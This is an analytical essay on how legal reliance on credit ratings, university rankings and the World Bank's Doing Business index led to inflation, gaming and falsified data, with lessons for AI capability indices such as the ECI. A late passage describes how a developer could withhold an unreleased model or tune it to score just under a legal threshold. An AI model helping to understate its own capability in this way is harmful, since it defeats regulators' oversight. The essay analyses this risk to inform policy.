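The early agencies sold subscriptions to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the borrowers instead. One explanation, given in Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), is that cheap photocopying arrived at about the same time, so agencies could no longer stop subscribers from sharing the ratings.

The new model had an advantage for regulators because everyone could read the ratings for free. But the agencies' customers were now the borrowers, who wanted high ratings because these lowered the interest they had to pay. By 2008, S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500.

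This change began before the SEC's 1975 rule, so regulation didn't create the conflict of interest. But regulation may well have worsened the conflict by making high ratings more valuable.

The agencies answered that their business depended on their reputation, and a former Moody's executive called the company's track record "our bread and butter". This argument was fairly convincing for ordinary corporate bonds, because thousands of companies paid for ratings and no single one contributed much to an agency's income. It was less convincing for mortgage securities, where a small number of investment banks brought one deal after another and each could threaten to take a lot of business elsewhere.

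### The failure in mortgage securities

To create a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells the right to the repayments in tranches. The senior tranche is repaid first, so it loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process, often with the lower tranches of existing mortgage securities. In both cases, the aim was to turn risky loans into as much AAA debt as possible.

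Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Commission figures reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* show that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to 42,625 securities in those years, including 9,029 in 2006, or about 36 every working day. The 2006 securities were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. By comparison, only six private-sector American companies had a triple-A rating in early 2010.

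The ratings collapsed within months. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agencies gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs in the first two weeks of July 2007. Benmelech's *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 2,000 downgrades of such products that November. About 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, and ten is enough to take a security from AAA to junk.

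The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies", though four of its ten members dissented from the report, as Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. A separate Senate investigation also blamed the agencies' simultaneous downgrades for helping to bring down the market. S&P denied that its downgrades were a cause, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. The Senate's account is plausible because rules based on ratings, such as Basel's, give many owners a reason to sell at the same moment.

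### Bad models or bad incentives

The agencies said they had made an honest mistake about an event that almost nobody expected. This explanation has some merit, because the rating of a senior tranche is extremely sensitive to a single assumption about how likely the loans are to default together.

Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is less than one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing crash, and each loan has a 32% chance of default in a crash and a 2% chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the senior tranche now loses money about one time in ten. An analyst who had seen only years of rising house prices could easily choose the first model.

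But poor models don't explain why the agencies departed from them. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained the data that one of the three big agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They built a simple simulation from the same information about the collateral, and it agreed fairly well with the agency's model on how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating (a correlation of 0.82). The agency's actual ratings agreed much less well with its model (0.49).

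The agency had adjusted the model's results, and 84% of the adjustments were upwards. On average, they added 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO that was rated AAA. The CDOs that looked worst got the most help:

| | AAA share in the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of CDOs with the lowest share in the model | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest share in the model | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

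An adjustment can be legitimate if the analysts know something that the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang tested some obvious candidates, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, but these didn't explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments also had worse downgrades later, which should not have happened if the analysts had been using good private information.

The agency had also relaxed its own standard. Until April 2007, about 91% of the AAA notes met only its published default limit for AA. In the published paper, Griffin and Tang (2012) conclude that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. In the draft, they estimate the difference in value at about $94 million per CDO.

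This is the best evidence that the problem wasn't just bad luck. It comes from one agency and can't show what its analysts were thinking, but the direction of the adjustments fits the conflict of interest well. The growth in revenue fits it too. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex products. Former Moody's managers told the commission that the company had come to put market share ahead of cautious ratings.

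### Choosing the best of several ratings

Even an honest agency can contribute to inflated ratings if the issuer picks which agency to use. Suppose three agencies rate a security, and each makes an honest error with a standard deviation of one notch. If the issuer publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. The same effect lifted scores on Chatbot Arena when developers tested many variants and published one.

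Ichimura (2009), in *Benmelech and Dlugosz The Credit Rating Crisis*, summarises a test of whether issuers sought ratings from several agencies and kept the most generous. The test used collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) backed by mortgages and similar loans. Tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. One would expect this if some issuers had chosen ratings that way, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded the ratings that issuers turned down, and deals with one rating may have been worse in other ways.

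CDO issuers also had the agencies' software for free, so they usually knew the model's result before they asked for a rating. They could change a deal until it barely qualified for the rating they wanted.

A similar selection happened inside the CDOs. The agencies' CDO models used the ratings of the underlying bonds as an input, so the builder of a CDO did best by buying the bonds that paid the most interest for their rating. These tended to be bonds whose ratings were too generous, which is how ratings can be right on average and still be wrong for the bonds that people choose because of them. The bonds that went into CDOs did pay more than others with the same rating, and their later downgrades were at least twice as severe.

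### What legal recognition is worth

None of this explains why professional investors trusted the ratings when they could see the high interest rates. Perhaps many didn't need to trust them. If a rule lets a bank hold less capital against an AAA bond, the rating is worth money to the bank even if it contains no information.

The economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found an unusually clean way to measure how the regulatory use of ratings affects bond prices. The Canadian agency DBRS had been rating bonds of American companies for years when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Its methods didn't change. Recognition only allowed regulated investors to use its ratings to comply with the rules. If investors had cared only about the information in the ratings, they would already have taken it into account, and bond prices should not have moved.

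Borrowing costs fell for companies with a better rating from DBRS than from the other recognised agencies, by about 0.39 percentage points for each notch of difference. The effect was strongest near the line between investment grade and junk, where the rules matter most. A company with $500 million of bonds would therefore save nearly $2 million a year for each notch. At S&P's 2008 rates, the fee for rating those bonds was at most about $210,000.

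Marcus Opp, Christian Opp and Milton Harris modelled how a rating agency behaves when the law relies on its ratings. In their model, the ratings can become useless even though investors understand exactly what is going on.

A hundred borrowers each want to sell a bond for $100. Sixty of the bonds are good and worth $105 to investors, and forty are bad and worth $90. The average bond is worth $99, so nobody will buy one without knowing which kind it is. A rating agency can find out by spending $1 on each bond, and it can charge borrowers everything they gain from a rating. If it examines all the bonds and gives AAA only to the good ones, it earns 60 × $5 minus $100, or $200. If it skips the work and gives everyone AAA, it earns nothing, because investors still won't pay $100 for an average bond.

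Now a regulator lets investors hold less capital against AAA bonds, which makes each one more valuable to them.

| Value of the capital saving per AAA bond | Agency's profit if it examines the bonds | Agency's profit if it rates all of them AAA |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 | No sales |
| $5 | $500 | $400 |
| $10 | $800 | $900 |

Once the saving passes $7.50, the agency does better by rating every bond AAA. Investors pay $109 for a bond they know is worth $99 on average, because the rule is worth $10 to them. Only the regulator relies on the rating for information. If each examination costs $2 instead of $1, the threshold falls to $5, so legal use does the most damage where the assets are hard to analyse.

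Opp, Opp and Harris find that when law gives highly rated securities a modest benefit, ratings can stay as accurate or even improve, because more deals become worth rating. Ratings risk getting worse when the benefit is large compared with the value of the information they provide. That fits the difference between corporate bonds, where ratings stayed fairly useful, and CDOs, where they didn't. But the model assumes a single agency and leaves out its reputation, which should make an agency more careful than the model predicts.

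Fund managers can have a similar motive even when no capital rule applies to them. A manager whose clients insist on AAA bonds may welcome an inflated rating because it lets him buy a bond that pays more. On this view, the buyers wanted generous ratings as much as the sellers did.

Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, divides reformers into those who blame the issuer-pays model and those who blame the legal privilege the SEC gave a few agencies. After reviewing the studies, he sides with the first group. The two explanations depend on each other more than that division suggests. Issuers had been paying for three decades before ratings failed on this scale, so payment alone doesn't explain the timing. And in the model by Opp, Opp and Harris, the agency inflates its ratings because it can charge issuers for the legal benefit.

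### More agencies did not help

Three agencies shared almost the whole market, so more competition seemed an obvious remedy. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether ratings from S&P and Moody's got better or worse where Fitch had become a serious rival.

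As Fitch's market share grew, ratings from the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, rose. They also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded and worse at predicting default. Junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Financial ratios from company accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch had a larger share, which suggests that the finding doesn't arise from Fitch choosing industries in which default was already harder to predict. Results were similar when Becker and Milbourn replaced Fitch's actual share with one projected from its position in 1995. Rating shopping doesn't explain the finding either, since S&P and Moody's rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the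 company pays.

The study's preferred explanation is reputation. An agency turns down easy money today to protect its future profits, and it has less reason to do so when a new competitor makes those profits smaller. The study covers only corporate bonds, so it offers little direct evidence about the mortgage crisis, but it gives reason to doubt that competition between rating providers will keep their scores honest.

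Fitch's arrival also mechanically loosened a rule. Many bond funds follow an index that Lehman Brothers used to run, which separated investment-grade bonds from junk. Until July 2005, Lehman used the lower of the ratings from Moody's and S&P. It then added Fitch and switched to the middle of the three. A bond rated BB+ by S&P and BBB− by Moody's had counted as junk, but a BBB− from Fitch now made it investment grade.

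### Taking ratings out of the law

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, required every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its rules and substitute another standard of creditworthiness.

Some of the replacements require judgement. A bank that buys a bond must now decide for itself whether the issuer has adequate capacity to repay, and a money market fund must determine that a security carries minimal credit risk. Both can still look at ratings, provided they don't rely on them alone.

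Capital rules require a number, so judgement wasn't enough. For loans to companies, American regulators chose a flat risk weight of 100%. A bank needs $8 million of capital against a $100 million loan whether the borrower is one of the safest companies in the country or close to bankruptcy. Nobody can shop for a better rating under this rule, but it gives a bank no reason to prefer the safer borrower. For securitisations, regulators wrote a formula that uses the share of loans in arrears and the losses the pool can suffer before the tranche is affected. This is probably the best replacement, because it uses facts about the loans that an examiner can check.

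State insurance regulators, whom section 939A doesn't cover, began hiring investment firms in 2009 to estimate the losses on insurers' mortgage securities, and used those estimates instead of ratings. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that the new system removed the capital buffer against unexpected losses on these securities. Insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded bonds.

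The European Union kept ratings in its rules and supervised the agencies. Agencies have had to register since 2009, and since 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority has inspected them and can fine them. It may check their procedures and conflicts of interest, but it may not by law interfere with the ratings themselves. Efing (2013) gives some theoretical support for this approach. In its model, the public benefits most when regulators keep ratings in capital rules and discipline the agencies.

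The reforms may not have made ratings more accurate. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank left the issuer-pays model largely in place. In April 2011, the year after the act, the Senate investigators suggested that the SEC use its new powers to rank the agencies by accuracy. A study of corporate bonds by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that agencies gave lower ratings after the act and issued more warnings about companies that didn't default, which suggests that they became more cautious but not better informed.

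Some of the old problems with ratings of structured products persisted even after regulators had supervised the agencies for a decade. Griffin (2020) studied collateralised loan obligations, which resemble CDOs but contain loans to companies, and found that 8% of AAA tranches didn't meet S&P's own modelling criteria. Managers were also trading loans in ways that made their portfolios look safer by the agencies' measures. Failing a model's criteria is much less serious than defaulting, and 8% is far lower than the 91% of AAA notes that missed the standard before 2007.

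Many rules and contracts still use credit ratings. When the SEC asked for views in 2008 on removing ratings from its rules, 79% of those who replied were against it. A small bank or pension fund can't analyse thousands of bonds, and if each institution uses its own judgement, some will judge generously. Congress told regulators in 2010 to stop relying on ratings. But in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve needed a quick way to decide which companies' bonds to buy during the pandemic, it required an investment-grade rating from a major agency.

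### How far AI indices resemble credit ratings

AI developers don't usually pay for their index scores, although some index makers sell them other services. Not being paid for scores removes the most direct incentive to inflate them. It also weakens the mechanism in Opp, Opp and Harris's model, where the agency earns more by serving the issuer than by finding out the truth. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can score a released model without asking its developer, much as S&P and Moody's rate corporate bonds whose issuers haven't paid.

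The parallel with credit ratings is closer for unreleased models. An issuer of mortgage securities could avoid a bad rating by withholding information the agency needed, and an AI developer can avoid an unwanted score by withholding the model. The developer could also run the published tests in advance and adjust the model until its score falls on the preferred side of the legal threshold, as CDO builders did with the agencies' software. Borrowers always wanted higher ratings, whereas a developer facing new legal duties would usually want a lower score, so the errors would understate capability rather than overstate it.

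The case of DBRS suggests that a regulator's recognition can immediately make a score valuable, with no change in method. An ECI score currently brings a developer some publicity. If a law used the score to assign duties, a single point could determine whether a developer had to meet them. The more burdensome the duties, the more reason developers would have to influence their scores.

A legal rule also needs a score to keep the same meaning for years. Becker and Milbourn count a general rise in ratings as a loss of quality, even if investors can adjust for it, because regulations are slow to adapt. Deliberate revisions can also affect companies' decisions. McCombs School of Business' *Credit Ratings Can Shape Corporate Financial Decisions* reports that when Moody's changed a policy in a way that made some companies look less risky, those companies took on more debt. AI indices change far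 more often than credit rating policies. Artificial Analysis, for example, published nine versions of its index in eleven months.

The most important difference between credit ratings and capability indices is that ratings can be checked against whether bonds default or get repaid. This feedback is slow, since many bonds run for ten or twenty years, but Becker and Milbourn used defaults to show that ratings had become less accurate, and later defaults showed that the AAA ratings of 2006 were wrong. Researchers can check whether a model with a high ECI also does well on a new benchmark or on real work, but no later event would prove that its score should have been 165 instead of 174. If legal use made an index less accurate, regulators might not find out for a long time.

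## University rankings and the World Bank's Doing Business index

No later event can prove that a university should have ranked tenth instead of second, and AI indices have the same weakness. University rankings are also weighted composites, much like the Artificial Analysis index. U.S. News & World Report has ranked American universities since 1983, long enough for researchers to see how the universities responded. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries in a similar way until 2021, when the Bank abandoned it after finding altered data.

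### How a university ranking is made

UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking* gives the weights that the 2026 U.S. News ranking uses for universities that, like UCLA, don't report admission test scores.

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Graduation rate, and how it compares with a predicted rate | 31% |
| The same two measures for low-income students | 11% |
| Graduates' debt and earnings | 10% |
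| First-year students who return for a second year | 5% |
| Opinion of leaders at other universities | 20% |
| Faculty pay, full-time share and student-faculty ratio | 11% |
| Spending per student | 8% |
| Research publications and citations | 4% |

U.S. News puts all the measures on a standard scale and adds them up. The opinion score comes from a survey in which presidents, provosts and deans rate other universities from 1 to 5. UCLA's average fell from 4.4 to 4.3 in the 2026 edition, and UCLA Alumni suspects this tenth of a point may have caused its drop in the ranking. The British company QS relies on opinion even more. Reputation makes up just over 45% of its world ranking, according to *Unwinding reputation in the rankings* (Ross, 2026).

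The universities supply much of the remaining data. They report some figures to the government, publish others voluntarily and send the rest to U.S. News, as Thaddeus (2022) explains in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*. QS also invites universities to submit their own figures. A ranking company can look for unusual numbers, but it can't easily verify figures such as class sizes.

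### How law schools changed to suit the measure

Sociologists call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. The best-known study of reactivity to rankings is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which examined the U.S. News ranking of American law schools. They carried out well over a hundred interviews with law school administrators and faculty, visited several schools and studied how applicants used the rankings.

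They describe two ways a ranking changes what it measures. One is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two schools are equally good, but noise in the data drops one of them ten places. Strong applicants choose the other school, so the lower-ranked school's test scores fall, and the next ranking puts it lower for a real reason. Reputation surveys add to this, because few deans know much about all of the nearly 200 law schools, and many probably remember last year's ranking.

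The other is commensuration, which means putting different qualities on one scale. A law school that trains local public defenders and one that trains Wall Street lawyers do different jobs. Once both have a rank, the first looks like a worse version of the second, and its dean has to explain the lower rank to alumni and the university president.

Schools responded by shifting scholarships from students who needed them to students with high scores on the admission test, the LSAT, and by sending glossy brochures to people who might fill in the reputation survey. Some also exploited the definitions. U.S. News counted only full-time students' LSAT scores, so these schools admitted weaker applicants to part-time programmes. If five students have scores of 150, 152, 155, 158 and 162, the median is 155. Moving the two weakest to the part-time programme raises it to 158, although the school teaches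 the same five people. U.S. News later started counting part-time students. Some schools also gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates, which improved the schools' employment rates.

The interviews are good evidence that these things happened and why people did them, but weaker evidence of how common they were. Administrators may also have blamed the rankings for choices they would have made anyway. Some of the changes, such as more staff to help graduates find work, helped students. Espeland and Sauder's later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, is gloomier. *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, an AAUP review, calls the book's picture of the schools' efforts to cater to the rankings "fairly grim".

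### Columbia's numbers

Some universities also reported false numbers. Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking at 18th in 1988 and rose to second by the 2022 edition, tied with Harvard and MIT. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, wondered why and compared the figures behind its rank with figures the university had published elsewhere.

He calculated class sizes from the course enrolments in Columbia's public directory. The directory doesn't show which graduate-level classes included undergraduates, so he did the calculation twice, once with nearly all graduate-level classes and once with none. Columbia's claim was far outside the range between the two results.

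| Measure (weight in the ranking) | Columbia reported | Thaddeus's estimate | Columbia's later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students (part of an 8% measure) | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | 57% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field (3%) | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Full-time share of faculty (1%) | 96.5% | 74.1% | |
| Students per faculty member (1%) | 6 | 8 to 11 | |

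Every discrepancy favoured Columbia. Columbia University admitted in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and degrees. Its new class-size figure was even lower than Thaddeus's estimate, though it covers a later year and he had found that classes were growing.

Columbia's spending figures are harder to judge. The university told the government that it spent $3.1 billion on teaching in a year, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements listed about $2 billion for teaching and educational administration, and another $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from the figures it gave the government. Thaddeus concludes that Columbia counted much of its hospital spending as teaching. This helped its rank because U.S. News counted teaching costs in full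 but scaled research costs by the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia. The classification may have been permissible, since the two reports follow different accounting rules.

The graduation rate Columbia reported was accurate, but it misled readers because U.S. News's definition left out students who transferred from other colleges. These students made up over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates and graduated less often. Including them would have lowered the six-year graduation rate from 96% to 92% and moved Columbia from sixth to 26th on that measure.

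Thaddeus also found that all the top ten universities appeared to leave graduate students out of their student-faculty ratios, contrary to the instructions. Many less prestigious universities followed the rules and looked worse as a result. Weak checking therefore puts pressure on honest institutions too.

The Hill's *The scandal facing college ranking lists, explained* reports that U.S. News moved Columbia down to 18th. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students (Reuters, *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit*, 2025). The settlement covered about 22,000 former undergraduates, and TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025) gives an estimate of $273 each if they all applied.

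### A dean goes to prison

The deception at Temple University's business school was deliberate. Its dean, Moshe Porat, was "almost obsessed with rankings", according to trial evidence summarised in the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (Chung, 2023). By 2014, Porat and two colleagues had worked out how U.S. News calculated its rankings, so they knew which numbers to falsify.

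They reported that every student in the online MBA programme had taken the GMAT, the usual admission test, when the true share was much lower. They also misreported grades, student debt and admission offers. For the part-time MBA, they mixed in data from other programmes to make the students look more experienced.

| | Rank before | Best rank | Rank after exposure | Students in 2014–15 | Students in 2017–18 | Students in 2018–19 |
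|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online MBA | 9 | 1 | 41 | 133 | 336 | 144 |
| Part-time MBA | 53 | 7 | 41 | 88 | 194 | 145 |

Prosecutors estimated that the extra students brought in nearly $40 million in tuition. A colleague had told Porat in an email that first place could add 100 to 200 students a year. Former students testified that they had chosen Temple because of its rank. The rise and fall in enrolment is unusually direct evidence of what a rank can be worth, though the scandal itself must have caused some of the fall.

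The false data went to ranking publications from at least 2010, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Moshe Porat, et al*. The trade website Poets&Quants spotted the problem in January 2018, when it questioned the perfect GMAT figure, according to its article *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Former Temple Business Dean's Appeal* (2025). A jury convicted Porat of fraud in 2021. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000, according to *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania.

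### The law schools walk out

In November 2022 Yale Law School announced that it would stop sending data to U.S. News, and Harvard followed the same day. Dozens of other law schools joined them, including Georgetown's. According to Georgetown's news digest, the schools thought the ranking method went against the principles of legal education. Yale complained, among other things, that U.S. News treated graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships as practically unemployed.

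Law schools could stop sending data to U.S. News but couldn't leave its ranking, because U.S. News used the information they have to report to the American Bar Association, which accredits them. U.S. News also cut the weight of reputation surveys from 40% to 25%, raised the weight of graduates' employment from 14% to 33%, and began giving full credit for the fellowships. Yale stayed first, tied with Stanford.

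The boycott worked quite well as lobbying. The most prestigious schools got a change they wanted, and the ranking became less dependent on private data. U.S. News made similar changes to its main university ranking in 2023. In *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, Kelchen (2023) calls the company's promise to stop using data supplied by colleges "mostly true". U.S. News also dropped class size and faculty degrees, the two measures on which Columbia had admitted errors.

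### A visa that depends on a ranking

A few governments have written university rankings into law. The United Kingdom's High Potential Individual visa, introduced in May 2022, lets recent graduates of leading foreign universities live and work in Britain without a job offer for two years, or three with a doctorate. Applicants need a degree awarded in the past five years by a university on an official list.

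The government originally listed foreign universities that were in the top 50 of at least two of three world rankings (QS, Times Higher Education and Shanghai's Academic Ranking of World Universities). In November 2025 it extended the list to the top 100 and capped applications at 8,000 a year.

Under the original rule, a university ranked 45th, 48th and 70th qualified, while one ranked 10th, 51st and 51st did not, even though its average position was much better. Even the best student from the second university could not apply, although a mediocre student from the first could. The first list of eligible universities had 37 entries, none of them in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, so the top graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology could not apply.

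Two features of the rule are sensible. It uses the list for the year in which the applicant received the degree, so a university's later fall doesn't take away a graduate's eligibility. It also requires two of the three rankings to agree, which gives some protection against errors in one. If each ranking had a 20% chance of wrongly placing a university above the line, and their errors were independent, at least two would do so about 10% of the time. The real protection is smaller because the rankings have overlapping methods. All three are based partly on published research, and two use surveys of academics.

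The errors can also be deliberate. In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that Saudi universities were paying highly cited researchers at other institutions to list the Saudi universities as a second affiliation. The Shanghai ranking counts highly cited researchers, so a university could improve its position by paying researchers for part-time contracts.

The government expected the wider list to roughly double the number of people who use the visa, from about 2,000 a year. There seems to be little research on the rule's effects, and none showing that universities have changed their behaviour because of it. Universities have little reason to, since the benefit goes to their graduates and a high rank was already valuable. A law that used an AI index would place duties on the very company whose model is measured, so the lack of evidence that universities responded to the visa rule is only mildly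 reassuring.

### Doing Business: when the subjects are governments

The World Bank began publishing Doing Business in 2003 and soon ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. By the time it ended, it covered 190 economies. Bank staff asked local lawyers, accountants and officials how a standard, imaginary company would register, get electricity, pay taxes and so on. Each economy got a score from 0 to 100 on each of ten topics, and its overall score was the unweighted average of the ten.

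Governments set targets for their Doing Business rank. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered Russia to rise from 120th to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018, and Russia had reached 28th by the 2020 edition. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, aimed for the top 50, and India climbed from 142nd to 63rd.

Some of this effort produced real reform. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries reformed more on the measured topics once the Bank published an overall ranking. In their survey experiment, a better rank made a country look more attractive to professional investors, which may be one reason for the reforms. India's 2016 bankruptcy law, which helped its rank, gave lenders a much more workable way to recover money from failed companies.

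Doing Business didn't always measure the rules that companies faced in practice. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared the index with surveys of firms and found little relation between the official time for a procedure and the time firms said it took. Many firms got things done much faster, probably through connections or bribes. A government could therefore improve its rank by changing the official procedure without changing much for most companies. India's score was based only on Delhi and Mumbai, which gave officials a reason to concentrate on those two cities.

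Changes in method also moved countries' ranks. Chile's position fell under its left-wing president, Michelle Bachelet, and rose under her conservative rival. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa (2018), of the Center for Global Development, recalculated the ranking with a constant method and found that most of the movement disappeared. The decline that Chilean voters had heard about for years came more from the World Bank's revisions than from Chilean policy.

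The Bank suspended the index in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities. Its own review that December found improper changes to four countries' data:

| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The altered data made Azerbaijan look worse. Most of the shifts in rank were small, but the seven places China gained mattered politically, because without them China would have fallen from the previous year's 78th place.

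The law firm WilmerHale investigated the index for the Bank and reported in September 2021. China had complained about its rank while the Bank's leaders were negotiating a capital increase that needed Chinese support. According to WilmerHale, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to test how including Hong Kong's data would change China's score. Staff also tried using only China's best-performing city. They eventually changed China's data on three topics until its rank returned to 78th. This resembles an index builder trying out weights until the preferred model comes first, except that the Bank's staff also altered the underlying data.

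WilmerHale blamed pressure from Kim's office, Kristalina Georgieva and Simeon Djankov. Georgieva was then the Bank's chief executive, and Djankov, one of her advisers, had helped found the index. Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her. The Fund's board reviewed the case and decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly. Although her role remains disputed, nobody seriously questions that staff changed the data.

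The Bank also had a commercial conflict of interest, because it sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on how to improve the business conditions that it then ranked. In 2021, an outside panel of economists told it to stop selling such advice. The Bank ended Doing Business on September 16, 2021, the day WilmerHale's report came out.

### What Business Ready does differently

The replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It has separate scores for a country's regulations, its public services and how well both work in practice. The Bank doesn't publish an overall ranking. It also surveys thousands of actual companies, which answers part of Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's objection.

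The Bank publishes the detailed answers and the scoring rules so that outsiders can recalculate every score and detect tampering more easily. A single altered answer may still be hard to spot, but staff can no longer adjust the calculation without leaving a trace. Leaving out the overall ranking offers less protection than it seems to, because journalists can easily average the three scores, but it does deny ministers a single official rank to promote.

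### What carries over to AI indices

Outright false data should be less of a problem for AI. Columbia held the full record of its own classes, but anyone with access to a released AI model can test it, and Artificial Analysis runs its own tests for this reason. For unreleased models, the developer holds the full record, as Columbia did, and outsiders have less to check its claims against. Thaddeus had a public course directory, and the journalist who questioned Temple knew that a 100% GMAT rate was implausible, but an unusually low score for an internal model may not look odd to anyone outside the company.

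Reactivity applies more directly to AI. AI developers already tune models to leaderboards, and the law schools show that institutions will also reorganise their admissions, budgets and staff around a measure when enough depends on it. The schools mostly did this without breaking any rule, so penalties for false reporting wouldn't have stopped it.

Doing Business is a warning for anyone who wants a public body to take over from private index makers. The countries that the World Bank ranked also owned it, and it needed their support, even though it didn't depend on them for fees as credit agencies depend on issuers. A government-run AI index would face similar pressure if the government wanted its own companies to look ahead of China's or wanted to spare them a new duty. An international body would face pressure from its member states. Under public ownership, the staff who calculate the scores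 would still need protection from their superiors.

The main benefit of Doing Business probably doesn't carry over to AI capability indices. When a ranking prompted a government to simplify company registration, the public benefited. A capability index rewards developers for making models more capable, which they already have plenty of reasons to do and which a regulator may be trying to slow. Ranking developers on their safeguards would make better use of the kind of competitive pressure that Doing Business put on India and Russia, provided the tests measured more than paperwork.

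AI index makers can copy Business Ready's separate scores fairly easily, and a regulator worried about hacking would learn more from separate scores than from a total. Business Ready's practice of full publication is harder to copy, because a developer that reads an AI test in advance can train on it. A country that reads the World Bank's questionnaire in advance still has to change its rules to get a better answer. Index makers could publish a test's questions after retiring it, which would let outsiders check old scores but would come too late for a company disputing its current one.

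## What would happen if a rule named an index

Suppose a law required the developer of any AI model that scores 175 or more on the ECI to publish a safety report and submit to an outside audit. In November 2026 the top-scoring model on the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 174, so Anthropic would not have had to do either.

### A line at 175 points

One point is well within the index's margin of error. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so this interval implies:

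standard deviation ≈ (165.76 − 159.33) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.95 points

If Fable 5.2's score is about as uncertain, the threshold of 175 is roughly half a standard deviation above it. There is then about a 30% chance that the model's true score is 175 or more and that the law has wrongly exempted it.

| Distance between a model's score and the line | Chance that the model belongs on the other side |
|---|---|
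| 0 points | 50% |
| 1 point | 30% |
| 2 points | 15% |
| 3 points | 6% |
| 5 points | under 1% |

A regulator could be 95% sure of a model's classification only if its score were at least 3.2 points from the threshold, so the classification of any model scoring between 171.8 and 178.2 would be in doubt. Epoch's trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year, and at that rate the frontier would take about five and a half months to cross that band.

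Several models are likely to be in the band at once, because the leading companies are so close. If the line had been at 160 in September, it would have fallen inside the intervals of seven models released by the end of July, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even the top scorer, Fable 5, was not clearly above it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra on the same day, and the law would have covered Sol, at 161.1, but not Terra, at 158.9. If the intervals are right, one or two of the seven classifications would probably have been wrong.

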